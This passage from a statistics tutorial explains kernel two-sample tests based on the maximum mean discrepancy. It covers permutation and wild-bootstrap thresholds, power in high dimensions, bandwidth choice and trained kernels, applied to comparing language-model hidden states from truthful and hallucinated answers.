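where the $c_l$ are independent standard normal variables. The weight $\lambda_l$ is the variance of the feature vectors $\phi(x)$ along their $l$-th principal direction.

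The formula follows from treating the MMD as a distance between average feature vectors. Even when $p = q$, the two samples have slightly different averages. Along direction $l$, the difference is roughly normal with variance $2\lambda_l/m$. Squaring these differences and adding them up gives $\frac{2}{m}\sum \lambda_l c_l^2$, and the unbiased estimate subtracts the expected value of this sum. For samples of unequal sizes $m$ and $n$, $1/m + 1/n$ replaces $2/m$.

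No printed table can list the thresholds, because the weights $\lambda_l$ depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution $p$. A t-test has a table because its statistic has the same null distribution for all normal data. For the MMD, the shape of the null distribution varies with the weights. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction, the distribution has a long right tail, and the 5% threshold is 2.0 standard deviations above zero. If the variance is spread evenly over many directions, the distribution is close to normal and the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations. The standard deviation, $\frac{2}{m}\sqrt{2\sum\lambda_l^2}$, also changes with the weights. A threshold found for one layer of a language model therefore doesn't apply to another.

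Gretton and colleagues approximated the null distribution by fitting a curve from the flexible Pearson family to estimates of its moments. The curve fit well in their simulations, but *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) describes such approximations as heuristics without rigorous guarantees.

The test gains power with more data because the statistic shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/m$ when $p = q$, but settles at the true squared MMD, which is positive, when $p \neq q$. The smallest MMD that the test can detect falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m+n}$, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

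### Shuffling the labels

The permutation test finds the threshold from the data themselves. It works as follows:

1. Pool the $m$ truthful and $n$ hallucinated states, and compute the kernel value for every pair.
2. Compute the statistic with the true labels. Call it $T_0$.
3. Shuffle the labels at random, keeping $m$ of one kind and $n$ of the other, and recompute the statistic from the same kernel values. Do this $B$ times to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
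4. Compute the p-value, which is the share of all $B+1$ values that are at least as large as $T_0$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b \ge 1 : T_b \ge T_0\}}{B+1}.$$

5. Reject the null hypothesis if $p \le \alpha$.

With 199 shuffles and a level of 0.05, the test rejects if at most nine of the shuffled values reach $T_0$.

The guarantee requires the points to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The true labelling is then equivalent to a random one, so $T_0$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values, and the probability that it ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. This argument holds for any statistic, number of dimensions and sample size, and *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) sets out a more general form of it. Ties can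 lower the error rate slightly below $\alpha$. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, break ties at random, which makes the rate exactly $\alpha$.

The 1 in the numerator counts the true labelling. Without it, a researcher who ran 99 shuffles and found no discrepancy as large as $T_0$ would report a p-value of zero, even though the true labelling is one of the possible labellings. Counting it makes 0.01 the smallest p-value that 99 shuffles can give, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 shuffles. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives the corrected formula.

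Exchangeability also limits what the researcher may do before shuffling. The bandwidth can be set to the median distance between all the pooled points, because the median doesn't depend on the labels. But if the researcher chooses the layer where truthful and hallucinated states differ most, they must repeat that choice after every shuffle. Otherwise the layer is chosen to maximize the discrepancy for the true labels but not for the shuffled ones, which makes the observed discrepancy look more unusual than it is.

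The four-number example is small enough to list every labelling. Swapping the groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so only the three splits from the earlier table matter, with estimates of 0.769, −0.124 and −0.645. The true split has the largest estimate of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. Moving the two groups a thousand units apart would not lower it, because the true split would still be one of only three. With three points per group, there are 10 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four, there are 35 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, so a result can be significant at the 0.05 level.

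### When the points are neighbouring tokens

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a permutation test is a test of exchangeability. The test can therefore reject either because the distributions differ or because the points depend on one another.

Suppose a researcher compares the 50 token states of a truthful answer about Canberra with the 50 token states of a hallucinated answer about penicillin. Shuffling the states mixes the two topics in each group, so the shuffled differences are small. The observed difference is large because the topics differ, and the test rejects the null hypothesis. It would probably also reject it for two truthful answers on these topics. A general claim about truthful and hallucinated answers would rest on one example of each, because all 50 states in a group come from the same answer.

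Several studies have measured how strongly a token's hidden state depends on the states before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, approximated each token's state as closely as possible with a combination of the preceding ones. With a context of 500 tokens, this explained up to 80% of the state's variance. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average correlation between states at different distances in a text. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the correlation fell with distance, but more slowly in deeper layers. The continuity of the text itself causes part of this dependence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features of the hidden states persist for longer in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

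Dependence reduces the information in a sample. If the correlation between states were 0.8 for neighbours and fell geometrically with distance, the average of 50 states would vary about as much as the average of six independent ones. Shuffling breaks up these runs of similar states, so the shuffled statistics vary too little and the threshold is too low.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, replaced shuffling with random weights. For samples of equal size, they pair the points as $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and define

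$$h(z_i, z_j) = \big\langle \phi(x_i) - \phi(y_i),\; \phi(x_j) - \phi(y_j) \big\rangle.$$

Multiplying this out leaves only kernel values: the two similarities within samples, minus the two between samples.

The average of $h$ over all $i$ and $j$ is the biased estimate of the squared MMD. To imitate the null distribution, the wild bootstrap multiplies each term by two random weights with mean zero:

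$$V^* = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} W_i W_j\, h(z_i, z_j).$$

The researcher draws many sequences of weights, computes $V^*$ for each, and sets the threshold at the value exceeded by only a fraction $\alpha$ of these $V^*$.

If the weights are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, this is a form of shuffling. A weight of −1 has the same effect as swapping $x_i$ and $y_i$, as *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) proves for a related statistic. For sequential data, Chwialkowski and colleagues instead let each weight depend on the one before:

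$$W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\, W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal variables. Two weights $s$ steps apart have a correlation of $e^{-s/\ell}$. With $\ell = 20$, the value in their experiments, the correlation is 0.95 for neighbours and 0.05 for weights 60 steps apart.

A run of similar tokens raises or lowers many terms of the statistic together. Independent signs would cancel most of this effect, but slowly changing weights treat the whole run alike and preserve it. The values of $V^*$ then vary about as much as the real statistic does under the null hypothesis. Because the weights average zero, they also cancel any real difference between the distributions. As the samples grow, the threshold therefore falls to zero while the statistic approaches the true squared MMD. For samples of unequal size, the method uses a separate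 weight sequence for each sample and subtracts the sequence's mean. (The printed formula for this case has a slip: the sum over pairs of $y$ values should have a plus sign and the divisor $n_y^2$.)

Chwialkowski and colleagues tested the method at a significance level of 0.05 on pairs of samples with the same distribution. Some samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which produces each point from the previous one, and others were synthetic sounds.

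| Data (same distribution in both samples) | False positives, permutation test | False positives, wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent points in both samples | 4.0% | 1.2–7.0% |
| Independent points against a Gibbs chain | 52.8% | 5.2–10.5% |
| Two Gibbs chains | 68.0% | 6.0–11.0% |
| Sounds | 96.5–99.5% | 11.4–14.5% |

The ranges cover different versions of the wild bootstrap or, for the sounds, different sample sizes. The wild bootstrap removed most of the false positives, but on the sounds it still produced more than twice as many as it should have. It detected real differences between the sounds in 60.0% of trials with the smallest samples (300 and 200 points) and in 99.5% with the largest (900 and 600).

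The wild bootstrap's assumptions are doubtful for hidden states. The theory requires each sequence to be stationary, with the same statistical behaviour at every position. Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between hidden states change with position, and that the states vary along more dimensions as a text goes on. The theory also requires dependence to fade faster than the inverse sixth power of the distance between positions, but Cagnetta and Acevedo cite earlier work that found much longer-range, power-law behaviour in deep layers. It also requires the two sequences to be independent of each other, but a response depends on its prompt. A p-value from the wild bootstrap on tokens is therefore an approximation of unknown quality.

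A researcher also cannot establish from the data that the points are exchangeable. *DOMIC* (2026), on detecting changes in sequences, shows that no procedure can certify this from a single sample, and that a test for exchangeability has "no positive content" when it fails to reject. The researcher has to justify exchangeability by how the data were collected. Taking one vector per answer, with a different and independently chosen question for each answer, makes that case much stronger.

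### Why no test can guarantee power

The permutation test controls false positives at every sample size, but no test can do the same for missed differences. The earlier example from Gretton and colleagues, in which $q$ picks from 10,000 points drawn from $p$, extends to any sample size $m$. If $q$ picks from $m^2$ points, there is about a 60% chance that $m$ draws from $q$ contain no repeats, and in that case no test can distinguish them from draws from $p$.

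This limits the power of every two-sample test. When there are no repeats, a test at level 0.05 rejects at most 5% of the time. Even if it always rejected when there was a repeat, its average power for $m = 100$ would be at most $0.61 \times 0.05 + 0.39 = 0.42$. If $q$ picks from a million points instead of 10,000, the limit falls to 0.055, barely above the false positive rate.

These distributions are hard to tell apart with the MMD because they are very close in it. For the standard normal distribution and the kernel of bandwidth 1, the squared MMD between $p$ and a $q$ built from 10,000 points averages about 0.00004. With 100 points per group, the unbiased estimate has to exceed about 0.015 to count as evidence of a difference.

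Guarantees of power therefore need an assumption about the size of the difference. Chatalic and colleagues prove that their test reaches any desired power if the squared MMD exceeds a certain multiple of $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the smaller sample. They cite an earlier proof that, for kernels that depend only on the difference between two points, no test can improve on this rate. Their theorem does not specify the multiple, so researchers can't use it to decide how many answers to collect. If the test fails to reject, the MMD is probably small relative to $1/\sqrt{m}$, but the distributions could still differ in ways the kernel is insensitive to.

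### What the test costs, and how to make it cheaper

The exact statistic requires a kernel value for every pair of points. With a few hundred answers, these values are easy to compute and the shuffles reuse them, so the whole test is quick. If every token is kept as a separate point, 1,000 answers of 50 tokens in each group give 100,000 points and 5 billion pairs. Storing the kernel values would take 20 gigabytes at four bytes each, and every shuffle must add them up again.

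Random weights can speed up this resampling. For a test that combines several kernels, *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) compared permutations with a bootstrap that multiplies kernel terms by random numbers. The two had similar error rates and power, and the bootstrap was much faster, though it still needed all the kernel values.

The linear-time statistic of Gretton and colleagues avoids most of them by using each point only once:

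$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_l = \frac{1}{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor} h(z_{2i-1}, z_{2i}).$$

With $m = 100$, the linear-time statistic averages 50 values of $h$ and ignores the other 4,900. These 50 values are independent, so their average is approximately normal, and the threshold comes from a standard normal table without shuffling the data. The statistic can also be computed as the points arrive, without storing them.

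The linear-time statistic is noisier than the full one. In the example with standard normal data and 100 points per group, its 5% threshold is about 0.126, compared with 0.015 for the full statistic. Its threshold also falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the ratio between the two grows with the sample size. In three of the four datasets on which Gretton and colleagues compared the tests, the linear-time test reached a given rate of missed differences with far less computation than the full test, but it needed far more data. This trade-off is a poor fit for research on hallucinations, where labelled answers are usually scarcer than computing time.

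Chatalic and colleagues keep all the data but simplify the feature space with the Nyström method, a standard way to approximate a large matrix of kernel values. They choose $\ell$ of the pooled points as landmarks and describe every point by its similarity to them. They then correct for the similarities among the landmarks, which gives each point a vector of $\ell$ numbers. The statistic is the distance between the two groups' average vectors. In their main comparisons they set $\ell$ to the square root of the total number of points. For 100,000 tokens, that means 316 landmarks and about 32 million kernel values instead of 5 billion.

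The approximation still controls false positives as well as the exact test, because the landmarks come from the pooled data without regard to the labels, so the permutation argument still applies. Choosing some from each group separately would invalidate that argument. The approximation can lose power, though, because it can't detect a difference that the landmarks fail to represent. The guarantee of power requires the variances along the principal directions of the feature space to fall quickly enough, and the slower they fall, the more landmarks the test needs. Where Chatalic and colleagues could also run the exact test, the approximation had about the same power. It also did better for the same computing time than *Compress Then Test* (2023), which replaces each sample with a small representative subset. But their data had between 3 and 14 dimensions, so these results may not extend to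 hidden states with thousands.

Chatterjee and Ramdas remove the shuffling instead. Their test takes the pairs $z_1, z_2, \dots$ in order, uses the earlier pairs to estimate the witness function, and checks whether the next pair agrees with it:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j<i} h(z_i, z_j), \qquad \eta = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}}.$$

If $p = q$, the earlier pairs don't help predict which member of the next pair will score higher, so each $u_i$ averages zero whatever came before, and the running sum of the $u_i$ is called a martingale. For large samples, $\eta$ then follows the standard normal distribution, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level when $\eta$ exceeds 1.645. In simulations with 200 points per group and up to 500 dimensions, the distribution of $\eta$ was close to normal.

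The test still uses all pairs of points, so its running time remains quadratic in the sample size, but it goes through them once instead of 200 times. However, it controls false positives only approximately in finite samples and has slightly less power than the full permutation test. The result also depends on the order of the data, since later pairs are compared with more predecessors. The theory does not cover the common practice of setting the bandwidth to the median distance between points, although Chatterjee and Ramdas did so in their experiments without visible harm.

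For a few hundred answers with one vector each, computing the exact statistic with permutations is fast enough that there is little reason to use anything else. Faster tests become useful when every token is a point, but they all assume that the points are independent or exchangeable, so they don't solve the problem of dependence between tokens.

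## Which differences can the test detect in thousands of dimensions?

With a few hundred answers, even a test with a characteristic kernel detects only differences whose MMD clearly exceeds the sampling noise. In thousands of dimensions, whether the MMD does so depends on the bandwidth, the direction of the difference and how the coordinates vary together.

### Bandwidths that are too small or too large

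If a hidden state has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two such states averages 8,192, so they typically lie about 90.5 apart. Under a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10, their similarity is about $e^{-41}$, or $10^{-18}$. Every pair of states then has a similarity near zero, whatever their labels. The few closest pairs determine the result, and the test has almost no power.

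At the other extreme, the kernel is close to a straight line in the squared distance:

$$k(x,y) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[x]-\mathbb{E}[y]\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The squared MMD is then the squared difference between the means divided by the squared bandwidth, and other differences barely affect it. The table shows this for the coordinate with values ±1 in truthful answers. The hallucinated values are ±3 in one column, which changes only the spread, and 0 and 2 in the other, which changes only the mean.

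| Bandwidth | Squared MMD, change in spread | Squared MMD, change in mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.0044 | 0.0097 |
| 100 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |

The noise in the estimate also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. With a very large bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel therefore effectively becomes the linear kernel, and the test keeps its power to detect a change in mean but loses its power to detect a change in spread.

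### The median heuristic

Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between the pooled points, as a compromise between these extremes. In the 4,096-dimensional example, this gives a bandwidth of about 90.5 and a typical similarity of $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, which is not close to 0 or 1.

This rule can choose a poor bandwidth because the median distance reflects the main variation in the data, while truthful and hallucinated answers may differ on another scale. Suppose the answers cover ten topics, and one coordinate places the topics at intervals of 100, from 0 to 900. Within each topic, truthful answers lie 1 unit to either side of the topic's position and hallucinated ones lie 3 units to either side. Most pairs of answers come from different topics, so the median distance is about 300. The squared MMD is 0.093 at a bandwidth of 1 but below 0.00000001 at a bandwidth of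 300.

*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses an artificial dataset called Blobs, in which the two distributions differ on a smaller scale than the main variance. Hidden states could easily have the same structure if a question's topic shifts them more than the truth of the answer does.

How well the median heuristic works also depends on the kernel. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) compared bandwidths on two problems where the distributions differed only in their means. With Gaussian data and a Gaussian kernel, the median bandwidth gave the most power. With Laplace data and a Laplace kernel, much larger bandwidths did better, and at the median bandwidth the squared MMD shrank exponentially with the dimension.

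One cause of near-zero similarities is a bandwidth computed from a different distance than the kernel uses. The Laplacian kernel adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and for two Gaussian states in the example this sum is about 4,622. If the bandwidth is the median Euclidean distance of 90.5, the similarity is below $10^{-22}$. The bandwidth should therefore be computed from the sum of absolute differences as well.

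### How many answers does it take to detect a shift?

For a difference in means, the power has an explicit formula. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, give it for two distributions that have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and whose means differ by a vector $\delta$. With $m$ answers per group and the linear kernel, the unbiased estimate averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. If the means are equal, its standard deviation is

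$$s_0 = \frac{\sqrt{8\,\text{Tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{m},$$

where $\text{Tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $\Sigma$. If the means differ, the variance rises to $s_1^2 = s_0^2 + 8\,\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta/m$. In high dimensions the estimate is close to normal, so a test at level 0.05 has

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 1.645\,s_0}{s_1}\right).$$

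If hallucination shifts the mean of the same 4,096 independent coordinates by one standard deviation along a single axis, then $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 1$, $\text{Tr}(\Sigma^2) = 4{,}096$ and $s_0 = 181/m$. With 100 answers per group, the threshold is $1.645 \times 1.81 = 2.98$, but the statistic averages only 1, so the power is 14%. With 300 answers per group, the threshold falls to 0.99 and the power rises to about 50%. With 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.30 and detection is nearly certain.

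The same formula gives the power in other dimensions, with the shift still at one standard deviation along one axis:

| Dimensions | 100 answers per group | 300 per group | 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 93% | over 99% |
| 4,096 | 14% | 50% | over 99% |
| 16,384 | 9% | 21% | 86% |

The number of answers needed for 50% power grows with the square root of the dimension. Most of these answers are needed because the direction of the difference is unknown. A researcher who knew the direction in advance could apply an ordinary t-test to the coordinate along it and reach 80% power with 17 answers per group, whereas the test on all 4,096 coordinates needs about 460. The direction has to come from other data, such as a linear probe trained on separate answers.

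Real coordinates are unlikely to be independent, and correlations increase the noise. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, the off-diagonal entries raise $\text{Tr}(\Sigma^2)$ from 4,096 to about 172,000, and $s_0$ rises from $181/m$ to $1{,}172/m$. By the formula, detecting the shift along one axis with 50% power then requires about 1,900 answers per group instead of 300. The actual requirement is higher, because one direction holds most of the squared variance and the null distribution has a long right tail.

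The classical way to account for correlation is Hotelling's version of the t-test, which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. With 300 answers per group, this matrix has 4,096 rows but a rank of at most 598, so it has no inverse. Ramdas and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Hotelling's test loses nearly all its power as the dimension approaches the sample size, even while the inverse still exists.

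A Gaussian kernel also loses power in these ways, but no more than the linear kernel does when only the means differ. Ramdas and colleagues proved that the two kernels have the same power for any Gaussian bandwidth well above the median, under conditions that include a fairly even spread of variance over directions. Their simulations suggest this also holds at the median. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth gives a squared MMD of only 0.000074, but the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is also small, at $0.0134/m$, so the ratio of signal to noise is the same as with the linear kernel.

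### Does the test work well in high dimensions?

Gretton and colleagues' results suggest that the test can detect differences in thousands of dimensions. On gene-expression data from two subtypes of cancer, with 2,118 measurements and only 25 samples per group, the test with a resampled threshold found the difference in all 1,000 repetitions. They also compared Gaussian distributions with different means, using 250 points per group and up to 2,500 dimensions. The t-test did best in low dimensions but weakened badly once the dimensions outnumbered the samples (the article has this comparison the wrong way round). In high dimensions, the kernel test beat every other method they tried.

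Reddi and colleagues reply that the results of such experiments depend on how the difference grows with the dimension. Moving the mean from the origin to $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ puts the two means a distance of 1 apart, whatever the dimension $d$, but moving it to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ puts them $\sqrt{d}$ apart, so the problem gets easier as dimensions are added.

"On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High ..." proposes comparing dimensions at a constant Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much information a sample carries about which of two distributions it came from. For Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction and means that differ by $\delta$, this divergence is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2$, so a fair alternative is $\delta = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which keeps the divergence the same in every dimension. Against fair alternatives, the power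 of the kernel test fell as the dimension grew, at every bandwidth tested. The same happened when a single coordinate had a variance of 4 in one distribution and 1 in the other. The error in estimating the MMD doesn't grow with the dimension $d$, but the squared MMD shrinks at least as fast as $1/d$.

Reddi and colleagues, citing personal communication, say the 2012 experiment used the shift $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The article itself describes 20 Euclidean distances between the means, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 50, with the results averaged over them. If the article's description is right, the distances didn't grow with the dimension, but the averaging would still hide much of the loss in sensitivity. In one dimension, where the estimate is not close to normal, calculating with the exact threshold shows that the test detects a distance of about 0.18 half the time. In 2,500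 dimensions, the formula above gives a distance of 0.96. Because 16 of the 20 distances exceed 0.18 and 11 exceed 0.96, this more than fivefold loss in sensitivity lowers the average detection rate only from about 80% to 55%.

The two positions are compatible. Gene expression in two types of tissue may differ in thousands of measurements at once, and each difference adds to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Suppose hallucination shifted each of 4,096 independent coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift would be hard to detect in any one coordinate, but $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ would be about 41, and the formula gives a power of about 70% with 10 answers per group. Whether a few hundred hidden states are enough therefore depends on the total size of the shift relative to the noise, which the number of dimensions alone does not determine.

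Ramdas and colleagues proved that, when all directions have equal variance and the direction of the shift is unknown, no test can guarantee more power than the kernel test in the worst case, so the loss of power is not specific to the kernel test. A specialised test can do better if the researcher has reason to expect a more specific difference, such as a shift in only a few coordinates.

### Differences in spread can cancel out

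Differences other than a shift in the mean are often harder to detect. *Generalized kernel two-sample tests* (Song and Chen, 2020) simulated Gaussian data in 50 correlated dimensions, with 50 points per group. When the mean shifted by 0.21 in every coordinate, the test with the median bandwidth had a power of 0.912. When every variance was instead 10% larger in the second group, the power was 0.071, barely above the false positive rate. Adding a 4% increase in variance to the mean shift lowered the power to 0.886, even though the distributions then differed in two ways.

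The squared MMD takes the average similarity within each group, subtracts the average similarity between groups, and adds the two differences. With the larger variance in the second group, squared distances average 100 within the first group, 110 within the second and 105 between them. At a bandwidth close to the median, the similarities are about 0.621, 0.592 and 0.607. The difference is +0.0146 for the first group and −0.0143 for the second, so they almost cancel.

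This cancellation arises because distances vary little in high dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional example, nearly all of them lie between 88 and 93. Over that range the Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line in the squared distance, so it has little of the curvature that the test needs to detect differences beyond the means. Ramdas and colleagues nevertheless found in simulations that, with enough data, the Gaussian kernel detected differences in variance that the linear kernel missed entirely.

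*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar failure in a related test, which uses distances to decide whether two sets of variables are independent. In high dimensions, the test has no useful power when the dependence is nonlinear and the individual coordinates are uncorrelated.

Song and Chen's statistic keeps the two within-group similarities separate, compares each with its average over all shuffles of the labels, and counts deviations in either direction. It splits into two uncorrelated parts, one equivalent to the ordinary MMD test and the other sensitive to one group being more tightly packed than the other. In their simulations, it had about the same power as the ordinary test for shifts in the mean and much more for changes in variance. If hallucinated states lie further from the centre than truthful ones, as Du and colleagues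 suggest, this test would be more likely than the ordinary one to detect the difference.

*A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels* (Song and Chen, 2021) describes a later version that computes both parts on blocks of the data. With 10,000 points per group in 100 dimensions, the test took 0.27 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for an earlier block-based MMD test whose bandwidth had to be tuned.

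### Combining several bandwidths

A researcher who doesn't know the scale of the difference can try several bandwidths, but must account for the added chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of bandwidths. With ten bandwidths and an overall level of 0.05, each test is run at 0.005 and needs at least 199 shuffles. This correction is stricter than necessary because tests with similar bandwidths tend to reject together.

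*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) presents MMDAgg, a method that reduces this waste. It runs a test at each bandwidth and rejects the null hypothesis if any test rejects at its corrected level. It uses a second set of resamples to estimate how often at least one test would reject by chance, then uses a search to relax the individual levels until that rate reaches 0.05. The method uses all the data for testing and controls false positives at any sample size.

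*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* combines the estimates themselves. It collects the squared MMD estimates from $r$ kernels in a vector $T$ and computes

$$T^\top S^{-1} T,$$

where $S$ is an estimate of their covariance matrix under the null hypothesis. This puts the estimates on a common scale and avoids counting the same evidence twice when two kernels give nearly the same answer. Small bandwidths can then contribute evidence of local differences, and large ones evidence of broad differences.

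Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) instead take a weighted soft maximum of the normalised MMD values, a smooth average that the largest values dominate. Their method, MMD-FUSE, can use the data to choose its set of kernels without setting any data aside, provided the choice doesn't depend on the labels.

These methods help most when the data have structure on several scales, as in the example with ten topics. They help less in the example with 4,096 independent coordinates, where small bandwidths make all the states look unrelated and bandwidths above the median all give about the same power.

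### Training the kernel

A single bandwidth also applies the same notion of similarity everywhere. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, trained a neural network $\phi_\omega$ to turn each point into features, and compared points by those features:

$$k_\omega(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x), \phi_\omega(y)) + \epsilon\big]\, q(x,y).$$

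Here $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the original points. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that the whole kernel is characteristic even if the network discards information.

Training adjusts the network and the bandwidths to maximise an estimate of

$$J = \frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1},$$

where $\sigma_1/\sqrt{m}$ is the approximate standard deviation of the squared MMD estimate when the distributions differ. This ratio follows from the formula for power in large samples,

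$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,\text{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{m}\,\sigma_1}\right),$$

where $r/m$ is the rejection threshold for the squared MMD. As $m$ grows, the first term dominates, so the kernel with the largest $J$ gives the most power. Maximising the MMD alone would be a mistake, since multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies the squared MMD by 100 without changing the test. In a comparison on four datasets, training for $J$ gave an average power of 0.761, training for the MMD gave 0.646, and training the network as a classifier gave 0.597.

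Training the kernel on the test data causes the same problem as choosing a layer for its large discrepancy. The permutation threshold is too low unless the researcher repeats the training after every shuffle, which takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues therefore split the data, train the kernel on one part, and run an ordinary permutation test on the other.

Splitting the data leaves fewer answers for the test, which reduces its power. In the 4,096-dimensional example, testing on 150 answers per group instead of 300 would lower the power from 50% to 21%, so the trained kernel has to make up for that loss. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that a kernel trained on too few samples will overfit. For a fixed set of base kernels, *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* instead uses all the data both to choose the kernel and to run the test, and corrects the null distribution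 for the selection.

Liu and colleagues tried their method on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later test set intended to be collected in the same way. Image classifiers are less accurate on the new set, but when its creators trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, they found no significant difference. Liu and colleagues trained their method on 1,000 images from each set and tested it on another 1,031, repeating this ten times.

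| Test | Share of tests that rejected "same distribution" |
|---|---|
| Deep kernel | 74.4% |
| Classifier, difference in average output | 52.9% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 45.2% |
| Gaussian kernel with trained bandwidth | 31.6% |

All four rates are far above 5%, so the two sets do differ, and the choice of kernel more than doubled the chance of detecting the difference. But on particle-physics data with four dimensions and 1,000 samples, the deep kernel had slightly lower power than the Gaussian kernel (0.113 against 0.132). Training a deep kernel also requires labelled examples, and many hallucination studies can't spare 1,000 per group.

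### Newer tests for local differences

The MMD can miss differences confined to a small region. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) addresses such differences. Its tests use a kernel and one part of the data to estimate the density ratio, which is how much more common a point is under one distribution than under the other. They then use this ratio on the rest of the data to estimate a divergence between the distributions, and set the threshold with a permutation test.

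One of these is the hockey-stick divergence, which counts only the regions where the ratio exceeds a chosen value $\gamma$:

$$\text{HS}_\gamma(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sup_{0 \le g \le 1} \big( \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_y[g(y)] \big).$$

The best function $g$ equals 1 where $p$ is at least $\gamma$ times as dense as $q$, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose $p$ is the distribution of hallucinated states and $q$ is the distribution of truthful states, and 5% of hallucinated states fall in a region that truthful states never enter. Elsewhere the two distributions have the same shape, but $p$ is 5% less dense. With $\gamma = 2$, the divergence is 0.05, all of it from that region. Swapping $p$ and $q$ would give zero, so the researcher should compute the divergence in both directions and use the larger value or the average.

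No divergence was best in every experiment by Ribero and colleagues, so they also combine several using MMDAgg's aggregation method. Their power guarantees assume that the difference is smooth enough for the kernel to represent. For most of the divergences, they also assume that the density ratio stays within fixed limits. Hidden states may not satisfy either condition.

*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compares a new test with MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE, a classifier, and single-kernel MMD tests.

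### What scaling the hidden states changes

If the bandwidth is the median distance, multiplying every coordinate by the same number does not change the result, because the distances and the bandwidth scale by the same factor. With a fixed bandwidth, this multiplication can push the kernel values between distinct points towards 0 or 1. A fixed bandwidth that works for one layer may therefore be useless for another whose vectors have larger norms.

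Rescaling each coordinate separately matters more. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1. That coordinate dominates every distance, and $s_0$ rises from $181/m$ to about $28{,}300/m$. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation in any other coordinate then takes more than 50,000 answers per group. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation (standardising) brings the number back to about 300.

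Standardising can also reduce the test's power. If hallucination shifts the large coordinate by one of its own standard deviations, the raw data behave almost as if they had one dimension, and the test reaches 50% power with about 8 answers per group. After standardising, it needs about 300 per group to reach the same power for the same shift. Whether to standardise therefore depends on whether one expects the difference to lie in the coordinates that vary most.

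The scaling must not depend on the labels. Standardising the truthful and hallucinated states separately would remove differences in their means and variances, while standardising the pooled states keeps the permutation test valid. The scales can also come from a large set of unlabelled answers, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones. With many more than 4,096 unlabelled answers, a researcher could estimate the full covariance matrix and remove the correlations, but this amplifies the directions in which the states vary least, including any that contain only noise.

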